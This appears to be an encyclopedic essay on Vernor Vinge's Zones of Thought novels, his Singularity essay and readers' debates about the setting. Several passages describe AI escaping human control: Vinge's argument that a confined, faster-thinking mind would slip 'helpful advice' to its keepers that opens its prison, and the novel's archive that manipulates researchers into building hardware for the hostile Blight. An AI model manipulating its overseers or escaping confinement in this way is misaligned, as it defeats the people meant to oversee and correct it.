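# The Zones of Thought: how Vernor Vinge's novels tie intelligence to place, and what early singularitarians made of it

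## Vinge, the Singularity and the problem of writing about smarter minds

The Zones of Thought are four nested regions of an imaginary Milky Way, the setting of three novels and a novella that the American writer Vernor Vinge published between 1988 and 2011. In the best known of these books, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), how intelligent a mind or machine can become depends on its distance from the centre of the galaxy. Near the core, no creature can think as well as a person. Earth lies farther out, in a Slow Zone that allows human minds but no true artificial intelligence. The outermost region is home to superintelligent beings called Powers.

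Some of the novel's early readers expected such beings to arrive in real life. The Extropians, a group active from the late 1980s to the early 2000s, were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Much of the early debate on superhuman intelligence took place on their email list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote on that list and later became a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, defined a singularitarian as a person who works to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. Max More, a founder of the Extropians, writes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) that he read the novel in February 1993. He admired the Zones as a clever way around a problem that science fiction writers had begun to face in depicting the future, a problem that grew out of Vinge's own forecast.

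### The Singularity

Vinge earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego in 1971, according to the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008). He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he had written nearly all his fiction during summer and Christmas breaks from teaching. He won five Hugo Awards, three of them for novels. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that he died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79.

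Outside fiction, Vinge is known for the Singularity. He first used the word in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He gave the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at VISION-21, a NASA-sponsored symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993) described the Singularity as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the old models of the future stop working.

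Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and smarter than any person. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". The link between a person and a machine might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge argues that because designing better minds takes intelligence, once something smarter than people does the designing, each improvement will come sooner than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had made the same argument in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge adds a comparison with evolution. Animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can try out solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thinks a mind that ran such trials much faster again would leave people about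 as far behind as people have left the animals.

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann also spoke of an "essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant a great deal of ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman minds are the essence of the singularity, and they are why he calls the world after it unknowable rather than merely surprising. In remarks from about 1997 that More reprints, he said that if a time traveller brought Mark Twain to the present, Twain could understand how the world works after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish given the same explanation never would.

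Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he held to that range in interviews for years. He never called it certain, because single neurons might do far more computing than most people then supposed. In that case, the computers of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, hardware progress would level off, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. In notes that he wrote in 2003 for a later reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, conceded that he had left out the objection he now found strongest, which was that people might have all the hardware they need and still fail to organize the parts into a superhuman whole. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every tenfold gain in hardware brings the same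 small improvement.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge complained that in most speculation about superintelligence, people only imagined an ordinary mind sped up. He introduces his terms for what they were missing in a parenthesis, while arguing about whether anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought that people could, and that they could use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given a few years, he is sure, the prisoner would come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time.

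This fast prisoner is an example of weak superhumanity, a mind of human kind that runs much faster than a human one. A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind, so no amount of speeding up a human mind would match it. Vinge admits that he cannot say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he uses a dog as an analogy. He asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy life, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. He adds that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up, which implies that the difference lies in how the mind is built.

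Vinge's dog example makes a good case that speed cannot make up for every limitation of a mind. It does not show that people stand to some higher mind as dogs stand to people, because people can use language, writing and mathematics to store and build on thoughts too large to hold in the head at once. Someone could accept Vinge's point about dogs and still believe that these tools would let a humanlike mind understand anything, given enough time.

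Later in the essay, Vinge writes that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at bandwidths far above those of speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of a self, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought these abilities were the best basis for guessing what the world would be like after the Singularity. He also found them the most disturbing part of the subject, because much of ordinary ethics assumes that minds are separate and stay the same.

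Vinge cannot have written *A Fire Upon the Deep* to illustrate the essay's terms, because the novel came out in April 1992, eleven months before the symposium, and he had drafted most of it by 1989. He did not present it as an illustration afterwards either. The essay's annotated list of sources includes two of his older stories and the *Omni* piece but leaves out the novel. He may very well have had the distinction in mind while he was writing, but the words "weak" and "strong" date from 1993, and it is readers who apply them to the book.

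### The writer's difficulty

If Vinge was right about the Singularity, the two kinds of science fiction he liked were hard to combine. He liked hard science fiction, which tries to stay faithful to known science, and stories on the scale of those by Olaf Stapledon, the British novelist who wrote histories of the whole cosmos. He explained to Blaschke that interstellar and even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a time after human beings had ceased to matter, which was sad because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

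In the 1993 essay, Vinge suggests that science fiction writers were perhaps the first people to feel the Singularity as a concrete obstacle. Writers of hard science fiction tell specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. Vinge had already made the point in *Omni* ten years earlier, where he wrote that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

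Part of the difficulty is plausibility, since an author has to explain why a starship captain in the year 5000 is no cleverer than the reader. The other part is that an author cannot work out in detail what a vastly smarter character would think or do without being that smart already. In a remark that the Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog reprints, Vinge called this a problem that writers face whenever they consider creating intelligences greater than their own.

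In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote of a "bag of tricks" that his colleagues used to deny that superhuman machines were possible or to keep them out of the plot. He told Blaschke that the trick is often easy to find once a reader knows to look for it. The superhuman minds may not exist yet, some force may keep them out of the story, or something may constrain them. Each of these, like a big enough disaster, lets the author keep what Vinge called "human-size characters".

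Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids portraying smarter minds by having every character miss the Singularity. It is the sequel to *The Peace War* (1984), and both novels depend on "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres inside which time stops. As Jo Walton explains in *Murder in deep time* (2009), people were using bobbles for various purposes when everybody else suddenly disappeared in a Singularity. Those inside came out, at widely different dates, onto an empty Earth. The Kirkus reviewer put the disappearance in the 23rd century and the main action some 50 million years later. None of the survivors saw what happened, and they argue about whether the cause was something else, such as alien invasion or nuclear war. Meanwhile, a policeman named Wil Brierson investigates the murder of a woman called Marta. Somebody shut her out of the bobble in which the rest of the settlement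 was jumping forward in time, and she lived alone on the planet until she died of old age.

This solution is efficient, because the characters know as little about the Singularity as their author does. Its drawback is that the minds beyond the Singularity never appear, and nobody can ask them anything. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* (2024) usefully contrasts the bobble novels, which divide the world in time, with the Zones, which divide it in space. Anyone who misses the Singularity in the bobble novels cannot cross the gap later, but the border between Zones stays more or less where it is. People can therefore live on one side while gods live on the other, with messages, traders and refugees going across.

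Vinge also paired the Singularity with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations in a galaxy old and large enough to have produced many. He told Blaschke that he thought of the paradox almost as the "dual" of the Singularity, the same sort of unknown but in space instead of ahead in time. He did not offer the Zones as a theory, though. In the same interview he called them a "gimmick" and "a very tunable restriction on progress". In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), he said that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

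### How Vinge wrote the Zones

The composition of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is unusually easy to follow because Vinge kept his working notes inside the manuscript file, as a programmer comments code. These hidden notes made up about a quarter of the file. In April 1993 Brad Templeton of the electronic publisher ClariNet suggested publishing them with the novel. Vinge describes how the book came about in his introduction to that annotated edition, *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*. He also warns that he revised the notes for clarity in 1993 and added some new thoughts. Many of the notes are undated, and an undated note is weak evidence of what he had in mind in 1989.

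The Zones began with the novella "The Blabber", which Vinge wrote over the Christmas break of 1987/88. By then he had worked out most of the background, including the Zones and the Tines, doglike aliens who think in packs, but not the details of the novel. In the novella, as Brown (2017) describes it in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, traders from the Beyond, a faster and cleverer region, visit a human colony just inside the Slow Zone to swap advanced technology for human cultural goods. The idea of a limit on minds that depends on place, with trade across the border, was therefore in print in 1988.

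Vinge was on leave for the 1988–89 academic year and finished a first draft of most of the novel in about twelve months. The half set among the Tines went smoothly from the start, but the other half, about a woman named Ravna, was "enormously difficult". In the earliest version, she was a secret agent working against the Straumli Realm, a warlike empire that had released a hostile Power called the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. She fled to a communications hub called Relay, where she took on a humanoid helper named Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. Vinge took this plot as far as the destruction of Relay before deciding it was too weak to keep.

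Vinge then rewrote the Relay scenes from scratch. Ravna became an employee of the company that runs Relay, which made the setting much easier to explain. He replaced Scrubscooey with Pham Nuwen, a man from the Slow Zone whom a Power has rebuilt for its own purposes. Vinge says Pham gave him "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths beneath it and the nature of the Powers, as well as a romance he felt able to write.

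The change affected how Vinge could write about smarter minds. A secret agent with a humanoid sidekick could only hear about Powers, but Pham has had one inside his head and can describe it in human words, with the gaps one would expect. Vinge still did not have to write a Power's thoughts from within. Unlike in *Marooned in Realtime*, though, he could include a character who had experienced a smarter mind directly.

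### The books, and the story of *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vinge did not publish the series in the order in which its events happen.

| Work | Published | Place in story time |
|---|---|---|
| "The Blabber" (novella) | 1988 | Last |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | 1992 | Second |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | 1999 | First, at least 20,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| *The Children of the Sky* | 2011 | Third, about ten years after *A Fire Upon the Deep* |

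Accounts differ on how long before *A Fire Upon the Deep* *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry gives 30,000 years, and others give 20,000. Neither figure fits the working date in Vinge's notes, which have the Blight awakening on 23 June 15988, because the prequel, with its many human starships, would then take place thousands of years before Christ. Vinge chose the date more or less arbitrarily to keep track of events, and thought it was about the earliest the story could happen.

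*A Fire Upon the Deep* opens at the lower edge of the Transcend, the region of the Powers, where researchers from the Straumli Realm (in the finished book a human civilization hoping to get rich) are exploring an ancient data archive. They wake the Blight, realize what they have done and flee in two ships. The Blight destroys one. The other carries the Olsndot family, many children in suspended animation and a hidden Countermeasure that might stop the Blight. The ship lands at the bottom of the Beyond, on the world of the Tines, whose technology is roughly medieval. One faction of Tines kills the parents and takes their son Jefri, and its ruler, Steel, pretends to be the boy's friend. Jefri's sister Johanna ends up with Steel's enemy, Woodcarver. Both sides start building cannon with the humans' knowledge.

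At Relay, Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian and the only human on the staff, meets Pham Nuwen, whom a Power called Old One has reconstructed from remains in a wrecked ship to serve as its agent. The Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One, which transfers its knowledge to Pham as it dies. Ravna and Pham escape on the *Out of Band II*, a ship owned by two Skroderiders, intelligent plants that ride mechanical carts, and set off for the Tines' world to rescue the children and find the Countermeasure. Meanwhile the Blight takes over whole civilizations, and aliens who blame humanity for it destroy Ravna's home worlds. With hostile fleets close behind, the travellers reach the planet, join Woodcarver, defeat Steel and recover Jefri. Pham then sets off the Countermeasure, which extends the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. It engulfs the Blight, but also thousands of innocent civilizations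 whose machines stop working, and trillions die. Pham dies too. Ravna and the children remain on the Tines' world, now deep inside the Slow Zone. Vinge told Locus in 2008 that what is left of the Blight's fleet is still on its way to them at less than the speed of light.

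## How the Zones work

The limits that the Zones place on thought and machinery are physical. The Publishers Weekly review of *A Fire Upon the Deep* describes regions where "different physical constraints allow very different technological and mental possibilities". A civilization therefore cannot overcome its Zone's limits through research and can only get past them by moving outward. A ship that moves inward loses abilities even if it is undamaged.

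According to a guide to the series on Stack Exchange, the Unthinking Depths take up the galaxy's central bulge and the inner half of its disk. The Slow Zone covers roughly the next quarter of the disk's radius, and Earth lies deep inside it. The Beyond forms a thick layer outside that, and the Transcend begins far from the main mass of stars and presumably continues into the space between galaxies. In *Introduction*, a preface to a later edition of the novel, the critic John Clute (2020) puts almost all of the galaxy's mass and stars in the Depths, which would mean that most planets can never produce anyone able to build a telescope.

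The table lists the rules from the core outward. In the novels, "automation" means machines and software that help people but are not minds themselves.

| Region | Living minds | Automation | Artificial intelligence | Faster-than-light travel and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Simple creatures, with no human-level thought | Simple devices only | None | None |
| Slow Zone | Human level at best | Useful, often elaborate | None | None |
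| Bottom of the Beyond | Human level | Unreliable, and worse with depth | No sentient machines | About a light-year an hour; messages carry little data |
| Middle Beyond | Human level | Good | Possible | Tens of light-years an hour; messages mostly text |
| High Beyond | Human level or a little above | Very good | Easiest here, but not far above human | Fastest in the Beyond |
| Transcend | Powers, far above human level | Close to magic | Superintelligence | Both, with no known limit |

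Vinge never sets out the rules in this form. The speeds come from particular ships at particular moments in the story, and readers have filled in some of the rest.

Accounts differ on what kinds of minds can exist in the Beyond. Brown, describing the novella "The Blabber", puts superhuman beings there, while Stratigery's blog post *A Fire Upon the Deep* allows sentient AI only in the Transcend. Clute says machines become conscious in the Beyond, and the Stack Exchange guide adds that intelligence there does not seem to go much past the human level. This is probably the best reading, since Clute notes that whole civilizations often leave the upper Beyond to become Powers, which would be odd if they could become Powers at home.

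### Gradual change, and what machines lose

Conditions change throughout the Beyond, not only at the boundaries between the four Zones, and the clearest evidence is how ships travel faster than light. A starship there makes a rapid series of tiny jumps, and its computers must work out each jump before the ship can make it. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* quotes a passage from the novel in which the *Out of Band II* makes ten jumps a second, each covering a thousandth of a light-year. That comes to 36 light-years an hour, or about 300,000 times the speed of light. Lower in the Beyond, the computers take longer to work out each jump, so the ship slows even though its engine has lost no power.

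The same gradient affects communication. The civilizations of the Beyond share a message network called the Known Net, which Vinge modelled on Usenet, the early internet's text discussion system. Meadows (2003), in *A Fire Upon the Deep: Special Edition*, a review of the annotated text, explains that faster-than-light signals in the novel carry so little data that people at a distance mostly send text, which software at the receiving end translates. In one of his working notes, Vinge reminded himself to explain the reason to readers, so that they would not expect a galactic network to be as fast as the local networks of 1990.

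The gradient can work as a defence. When the Blight takes over a communications company in the High Beyond, someone posts a warning on the Net against accepting any message in a High Beyond format. The warning advises sites to send all traffic through relays in the Middle Beyond, which would translate it into simple trade languages and back. Presumably, a message sophisticated enough to seize a computer would not survive translation by machines too simple to run it.

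The Zones affect living brains much less than machines. Meadows writes that both kinds of thought become less efficient toward the core, and this must be true in the Depths, where people could not think as people at all. In the part of the galaxy where the story happens, though, only the machines visibly get worse. Ravna and Pham plan, argue and bluff as well at the Bottom of the Beyond as they did at Relay, while their ship's computers become steadily less reliable. A good machine can match a person in the High Beyond, but by the time the ship reaches the Bottom, the people on board think better than its computers.

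A machine may also work in a Zone where nobody could have designed it. Ravna has read about devices "made in the Transcend, but for use at the Bottom of the Beyond". Such a device contains nothing sentient and breaks no rule of the place where it runs, but its makers were clever enough to get the most out of what the rules allow. One character compares the lower Zones to the deep ocean, where surface creatures cannot easily go but things they have made keep drifting down.

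Some of these goods wear out. In a comment on Jo Walton's Reactor essay *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008), a reader recalls that the traders in "The Blabber" bring antigravity material into the Slow Zone, where it works for a while and then fails. The same novella has a Transcendent device that sends messages faster than light from inside the Slow Zone but dims the local sun by about one per cent. So the "None" in the table's second row has at least one exception.

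### Boundaries that move

The borders between the Zones shift, as a shoreline does. The border between the Beyond and the Slow Zone matters most to travellers, because a shift can leave a nearby ship inside the Slow Zone. Its faster-than-light drive then stops working, and the crew cannot send long-distance messages to call for help.

Careful captains near the Bottom therefore carry a second kind of engine. Fantasy Literature's *A Fire Upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge* mentions ramjets, which would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars and burn it as fuel. A ramjet needs no faster-than-light physics, but it cannot reach the speed of light. If the border moved outward until it was ten light-years past a ship, the ship would need more than ten years to cross a distance that had previously taken ten hours at one light-year an hour. Ships in these regions also carry coldsleep, a form of suspended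 animation, so that the crew can survive the trip. Neither precaution would help a ship that strayed into the Unthinking Depths, because the crew would no longer be clever enough to run it.

People in the Beyond know about small surges and plan for them, but they have no record of the largest kind. Pham calls it the surge "nobody believes, because no one's left to record it". Anyone who lives through one is in the Slow Zone and cannot send word to the Beyond.

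### The descent of the *Out of Band II*

The ship on the novel's central voyage encounters most of these effects in order. Print editions include a map of the Zones showing the ship's course.

The ship leaves Relay before its crew have finished preparing it. The Blight's attack has crippled it, but it gets away at almost 50 light-years an hour. Apart from the damage, everything aboard still works as it normally does in the Beyond.

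The ship loses speed first. As it descends through the Beyond, its computers need longer for each jump, and deep in the Middle Beyond it covers just over 30 light-years an hour. The crew float in free fall and cannot feel the jumps, though the nearer stars move across the sky.

They stop for repairs at a trading settlement called Harmonious Repose. SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a chapter-by-chapter study guide, records that they pay with 217 "flamed trellises", ornate carbon objects that some races of the Middle Beyond prize. The bargain covers repairs and possibly a refit of the ship's antigravity. The stop ends in an ambush. Pham, wounded, wakes 30 hours later to find the ship 60 light-years away, an average of two light-years an hour. Depth cannot explain all of the drop in speed, since the ship had been damaged since Relay and the crew left in the middle of a fight.

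After that the computers themselves begin to fail. Translation programs get worse as the ship nears the Slow Zone, and Meadows suspects a joke about Usenet, where a garbled post might just be the work of a struggling translator. Blueshell, one of the Skroderiders, correctly warns that Pham's security restrictions are making unstable automation more dangerous. While the crew are installing new software, several faults combine to start a fire in the workshop. The fire reaches Pham's armour, which explodes. The explosion destroys the workshop and badly weakens the rocket drive, and the ship loses half its water. Vinge worried about whether readers would accept accidents of this kind. In a note on one cascade of computer failures, he wondered how many people in 1992 would believe that such apparently unconnected faults could happen together, and he guessed that by about 1996 they would be a cliché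 of the news.

Less than a week from Tines' World, Pham tries to persuade a fleet of human survivors to attack the Blight's ships. Bandwidth is so low that the ship's computers animate the faces on his screen from old data. Pham notices only afterwards that the other side never sent any pictures to update them. Ravna works out that the Blight controls the fleet's command. The crew can no longer trust the messages they receive, because at such low bandwidth they can't tell who is speaking.

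Then a huge surge drops the ship into the Slow Zone. The faster-than-light drive and all communications stop at once. The ship's automation announces "Transition to Slowness detected" too late for the warning to help, and Pham and Blueshell have to run the ship with basic manual commands. On Tines' World, Jefri worries because Ravna has missed four of their scheduled talks. SuperSummary's guide treats the episode as living and artificial intellects both losing their higher powers, but its own account of the chapter shows the crew losing their instruments, not becoming less intelligent.

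When the surge passes, the ship returns to the Beyond, but the pursuing fleets happen to return first, so the ship's lead shrinks. Part of the human fleet mutinies and takes heavy losses in a battle to reduce the Blight's forces, while the *Out of Band II* goes on alone to Tines' World. The planet is at first at the Bottom of the Beyond, not in the Slow Zone, where Fantasy Literature's reviewer places it. Its castles and cannon make the mistake understandable, but in the Slow Zone Jefri could never have talked to Relay, and no rescuer could have reached him for years.

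### What Countermeasure does

The crew have spent the voyage guessing about the object in the children's ship. Once Pham is joined to it, he learns that the disturbances along the way were Countermeasure "trying to act, but without coordination". So the object the crew were travelling to find had apparently caused the surge that trapped the *Out of Band II*.

With Pham guiding it, Countermeasure first pulls the border inward, using local energy, apparently from the planet's sun. The region around Tines' World, which had been the Bottom of the Beyond, comes to resemble the High Beyond or even the Low Transcend. This also helps the Blight's fleet, which had been almost two days away. It speeds up to 20 light-years an hour and is suddenly two hours away. The fleet is therefore about 40 light-years off, and must have been covering a little under one light-year an hour before. Soon afterwards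 it is 30 light-years out and five minutes away, a speed of 360 light-years an hour.

This is the best evidence in the book that place alone sets a ship's speed. It is hard to tell how much of the *Out of Band II*'s slowing is due to its damage, but here the same ships on the same course go hundreds of times faster because conditions around them have changed.

The border then reverses direction. Vinge compares it to a tsunami, in which the sea draws back from the beach before the wave arrives. The Slow Zone sweeps outward over the fleet and continues past it. Pham cannot say whether it will rise a thousand light-years or ten thousand. It may reach the Transcend and seal in the Blight where it is, and Pham thinks the same thing must have defeated the Blight five billion years earlier.

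The Slow Zone permits human-level minds, so the survivors can think as well as they ever did. Trillions die because they had trusted machines with things that a person cannot do by hand. The matt.sh reviewer mentions artificial immune systems, automated planetary defences and trade between the stars. On many worlds all of these would have stopped together, with no possible help from outside. Ravna knows that most of the people above her have done nothing wrong, but the wave is already on its way when she asks Pham how high it will go.

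The narrator calls the change as deep and permanent as the slowness of Old Earth, but it may be less permanent than that. The same reviewer points out that in *The Children of the Sky* the remaining ships of the Blight's fleet occasionally move in bursts of speed that should be impossible inside the Slow Zone. Vinge did not publish another novel in the series to explain them.

### What Vinge left unexplained

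Vinge never says what physical quantity differs from Zone to Zone. Clute writes that atomic interactions run faster in the Slow Zone than in the Depths, and he traces the idea to Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been hampering electrical and chemical processes, and everyone on Earth becomes far more intelligent. The matt.sh reviewer guesses that the speed of light, or of any signal, has exceptions that grow larger farther out, and that the borders roughly follow the galaxy's average density. He admits that this does not explain why living brains should fail in the Depths.

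Some readers find the silence annoying. The Stratigery blogger objects that people in the story take the Zones for granted or work around them, when something so consequential should have prompted scientific research everywhere. The complaint is fair for the Beyond, where people can watch their own machines degrade as they travel, but weaker for the Slow Zone. Walton (2011) observes in *A Finite Future* that the people of *A Deepness in the Sky* have never been outside the Slow Zone, so to them it is simply the universe.

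The characters argue about whether anyone made the Zones, and Tor Publishing Group's description of *A Fire Upon The Deep* leaves the question open. Walton writes as though superhuman beings had divided the galaxy for unknown reasons. The matt.sh reviewer calls the Zones proven artificial, citing what Pham says while joined to Countermeasure: "It was designed by something beyond the Powers." But Pham is talking about Countermeasure, so his words show only that somebody knew how to move a border, not that they made it.

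Better evidence comes from a May 1997 online discussion of the ending. In *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, Feynman (1997) reported that he had asked Vinge about this a few years before. Vinge told him that he had meant the Zones to be artificial, made by something that is to the Powers what the Powers are to people, but that nothing in the book depends on this. This is a second-hand report of a private conversation, but it is specific and early, and Feynman had no obvious reason to invent it. It is also compatible with Vinge's later remark that the Zones were just a fiction to make the stories possible, since that remark is about why he needed them.

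Readers have had trouble finding a good reason for anyone to have made the Zones. The message that Feynman was answering proposed that the universe is naturally like the High Transcend, and that the makers added the Zones partly to deal with the Blight and partly to protect young civilizations. The programmer Hal Finney replied the same day in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* (1997), taking up the novel's suggestion that the Zones shelter intelligent gas clouds, the "Cloud People", in the galactic core. He saw no reason to believe in such clouds, since no probe could go there and return. He also wondered how a cloud could think where no other kind of mind can.

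Finney also disliked the idea that the Zones protect young civilizations, because the Slow Zone seemed like overkill, condemning much of the galaxy to a limited standard of living. He would have extended the Beyond down to the core, so that everyone could have fast travel while the Powers stayed far above. The Blight suggests a possible reason for the Slow Zone. It takes over civilizations throughout the Beyond and sends a fleet to the very Bottom, and a galaxy without a Slow Zone would have had nothing to stop it with. This explains why the makers would want a Slow Zone that they could extend in an emergency, but it is hard to see why they would keep so much of the galaxy in one for billions of years.

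### Does place change the cost of computing?

One reader has proposed that consciousness and faster-than-light travel each depend on running certain algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. Local physics would limit what computing devices anyone can build, and the devices would determine how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the task. In the Transcend the growth is linear, so a task twice as large takes twice as many steps. In the Beyond it is polynomial, which means the number of steps grows as a power of the task's size, and that power rises as one descends. Farther down the growth becomes exponential, and the number of steps doubles each time the task grows by one unit. This happens at the Slow Zone for faster-than-light travel and at the Depths for consciousness.

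The differences are enormous even for a small problem. The times here assume a computer that performs a million steps a second.

| How the cost grows | Where, on this proposal | Steps for a problem of size 50 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Transcend | 50 | 0.00005 seconds |
| Cubic (one kind of polynomial) | Part of the Beyond | 125,000 | An eighth of a second |
| Exponential | Slow Zone or Depths | About 10<sup>15</sup> | About 36 years |

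Raising the size from 50 to 60 nearly doubles the cubic running time, but it multiplies the exponential running time by 1,024, from 36 years to more than 36,000.

The star drive fits this well. An eighth of a second is close to the tenth of a second that the *Out of Band II* needs for each jump in the Middle Beyond. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows how a drive could be practical in one place and useless in another without any change to the engine. Stronger evidence is that the ship in the novel could make longer jumps, but the computing time would then be "substantially worse". If computing time were proportional to the length of the jump, the ship's speed would be the same for long and short jumps. The crew's preference for short jumps means that computing time rises faster than distance, as it would with a power greater than one.

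Much the same slowing would occur, however, if computers at the Bottom were simply fifty times slower at everything. The proposal improves on that alternative only at the edge of the Slow Zone, where faster-than-light travel stops altogether, and it has a problem there too. Exponential running times rule out large problems but not small ones. A problem of size 10 takes 1,024 steps, so a ship in the Slow Zone should be able to make very short jumps, or use answers it worked out earlier in the Beyond. No ship in the novels does either. Walton describes faster-than-light travel in the Slow Zone as "flat out impossible", which is a stronger condition than needing a very long computation.

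Transcendent devices that work at the Bottom are easier to explain. Finding a good design may take an immense search, but running the finished design takes little computing. The makers do the search in the Transcend, where large computations are easy, and the user only has to run the result.

The most striking apparent fit involves secret codes. In the novel, experienced people in the Beyond distrust public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. Its safety depends on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that would take an eavesdropper too long to solve. The characters prefer one-time pads, which are random keys as long as the message. The sender combines the pad with the message bit by bit and never uses it again. Without the key, no amount of computing will recover the text. When the story begins, the *Out of Band II* is carrying one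 third of such a pad, which the buyer must combine with two other pieces. The crew later use their third for the call to the human fleet.

Members of Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, discussed this in January 1995. In a post titled *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Dai (1995) thought the characters' distrust was sensible, because nobody in a universe with Zones can know how much computing power an enemy has. A month later, in *Re: Vinge on PKE?*, Gillogly (1995) made the same point about factoring, which people in the faster Zones could do easily. If breaking a code takes exponential work on Earth but only polynomial or linear work in the Transcend, a code that is safe here would be worthless there, as the proposal requires.

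But in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep* (Hughes, 1995), Cypherpunks co-founder Eric Hughes told Dai that he had asked Vinge about this a few months earlier. Vinge had been thinking that some advance in theory might make public-key cryptography ridiculous, and had not considered the relative power of computers in different Zones. Hughes said Vinge "got lucky", since the explanation based on relative computing power works much better in the story. The detail that best supports the proposal is therefore no evidence that Vinge based the Zones on the theory of the computing resources that problems require. Hughes also saw hints in the novel of computing beyond Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do. If he read those correctly, some machines in the higher Zones can solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time, and a scale of computing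 resources cannot describe them.

Other parts of the setting are also hard to reconcile with the proposal. Antigravity material fails in the Slow Zone, and Walton lists real nanotechnology among the things that cannot work there. A supporter could say that both depend on constant hidden computation, but that isn't in the books. Not every computation in the Slow Zone can require exponential resources, because Walton describes starships in *A Deepness in the Sky* running on many layers of very old software without trouble. Brains are the hardest part to explain. A person in the Slow Zone is conscious and no machine there can be, yet the proposal treats both as devices running an algorithm for consciousness. Neither Vinge nor the reader who made the proposal explains why neurons could run it there when no processor can.

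## How the novel portrays minds above the human limit

The plot of *A Fire Upon the Deep* requires superintelligent characters, and Vinge (1992) admits at the start of the prologue that he cannot really portray them: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." The matt.sh reviewer reads this as the author wondering aloud how to narrate a story with gods in it. An omniscient narrator normally knows what every character thinks, but Vinge could only give this narrator thoughts he was able to work out himself.

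The narrator roughly translates superhuman minds into human terms. When the newly woken Blight reacts to a narrow escape, it has "things more, and less, than a human might feel". "Try emotions," the narrator suggests, and lists elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. A little later the Blight is in a mood that a person might call triumph, though "simple hunger might be more accurate". Near the end of the book, Pham is joined to Countermeasure and has minutes to live. Nobody in the Slow Zone or the Beyond could describe what he experiences, so the narrator uses a simile in which Pham and Old One stand on a vast beach whose grains of sand are planets and stars.

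Vinge was reluctant to write from these viewpoints. "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" he complained in a working note on the prologue. He also cut a line asking what emotion a fungus needs when it simply exists and spreads, because the line clashed with his description of Countermeasure, which looks like mould. But the cut removed the one place where he had denied the Blight human feelings instead of giving it some. He considered narrating Pham's death from the viewpoint of the programs that Old One had left in Pham's head, adding a "[gulp]", and noted that the usual weakness of such scenes was being inside a "godly" character.

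### The High Lab

The archive that holds the Blight lies under a small dead planet just inside the Transcend. The archive has been cut off from every network for perhaps five billion years. "Archaeologist programmers" from Straum come to study it, bringing their families and expecting to stay one to five years. They plan to write their own access protocols, skim the top of the archive, find out where and when it came from, learn a secret or two that will make their civilization rich, and then sell the location. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb, and they know stories of other races that played with such things and burned.

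Vinge worried in a note that this version seemed to disparage the pursuit of wealth, which he did not want to do. He noted that the earlier "war version" had at least been morally improper. He toned down the greed in June 1991, and the researchers in the finished book are neither wicked nor especially careless.

They have sensible reasons for feeling safe. The archive is not alive and contains no automation of its own, and they will use only their own machines, which they know to be clean. They are also wary of building a network link, because some Power might use it to grab what they have found.

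None of this turns out to matter, because the archive contains instructions that the researchers' machines carry out. Following these "recipes", the machines build data structures, then a local network faster than anything on Straum, then more nodes, which other recipes modify. The archive is pleasant to use, and its translation keys lead visitors from one level to the next. After about a year, the researchers' own computers are only front ends to equipment that none of the researchers designed. The Blight did not need to be active in the archive, because the researchers were willing to build the hardware it would run on.

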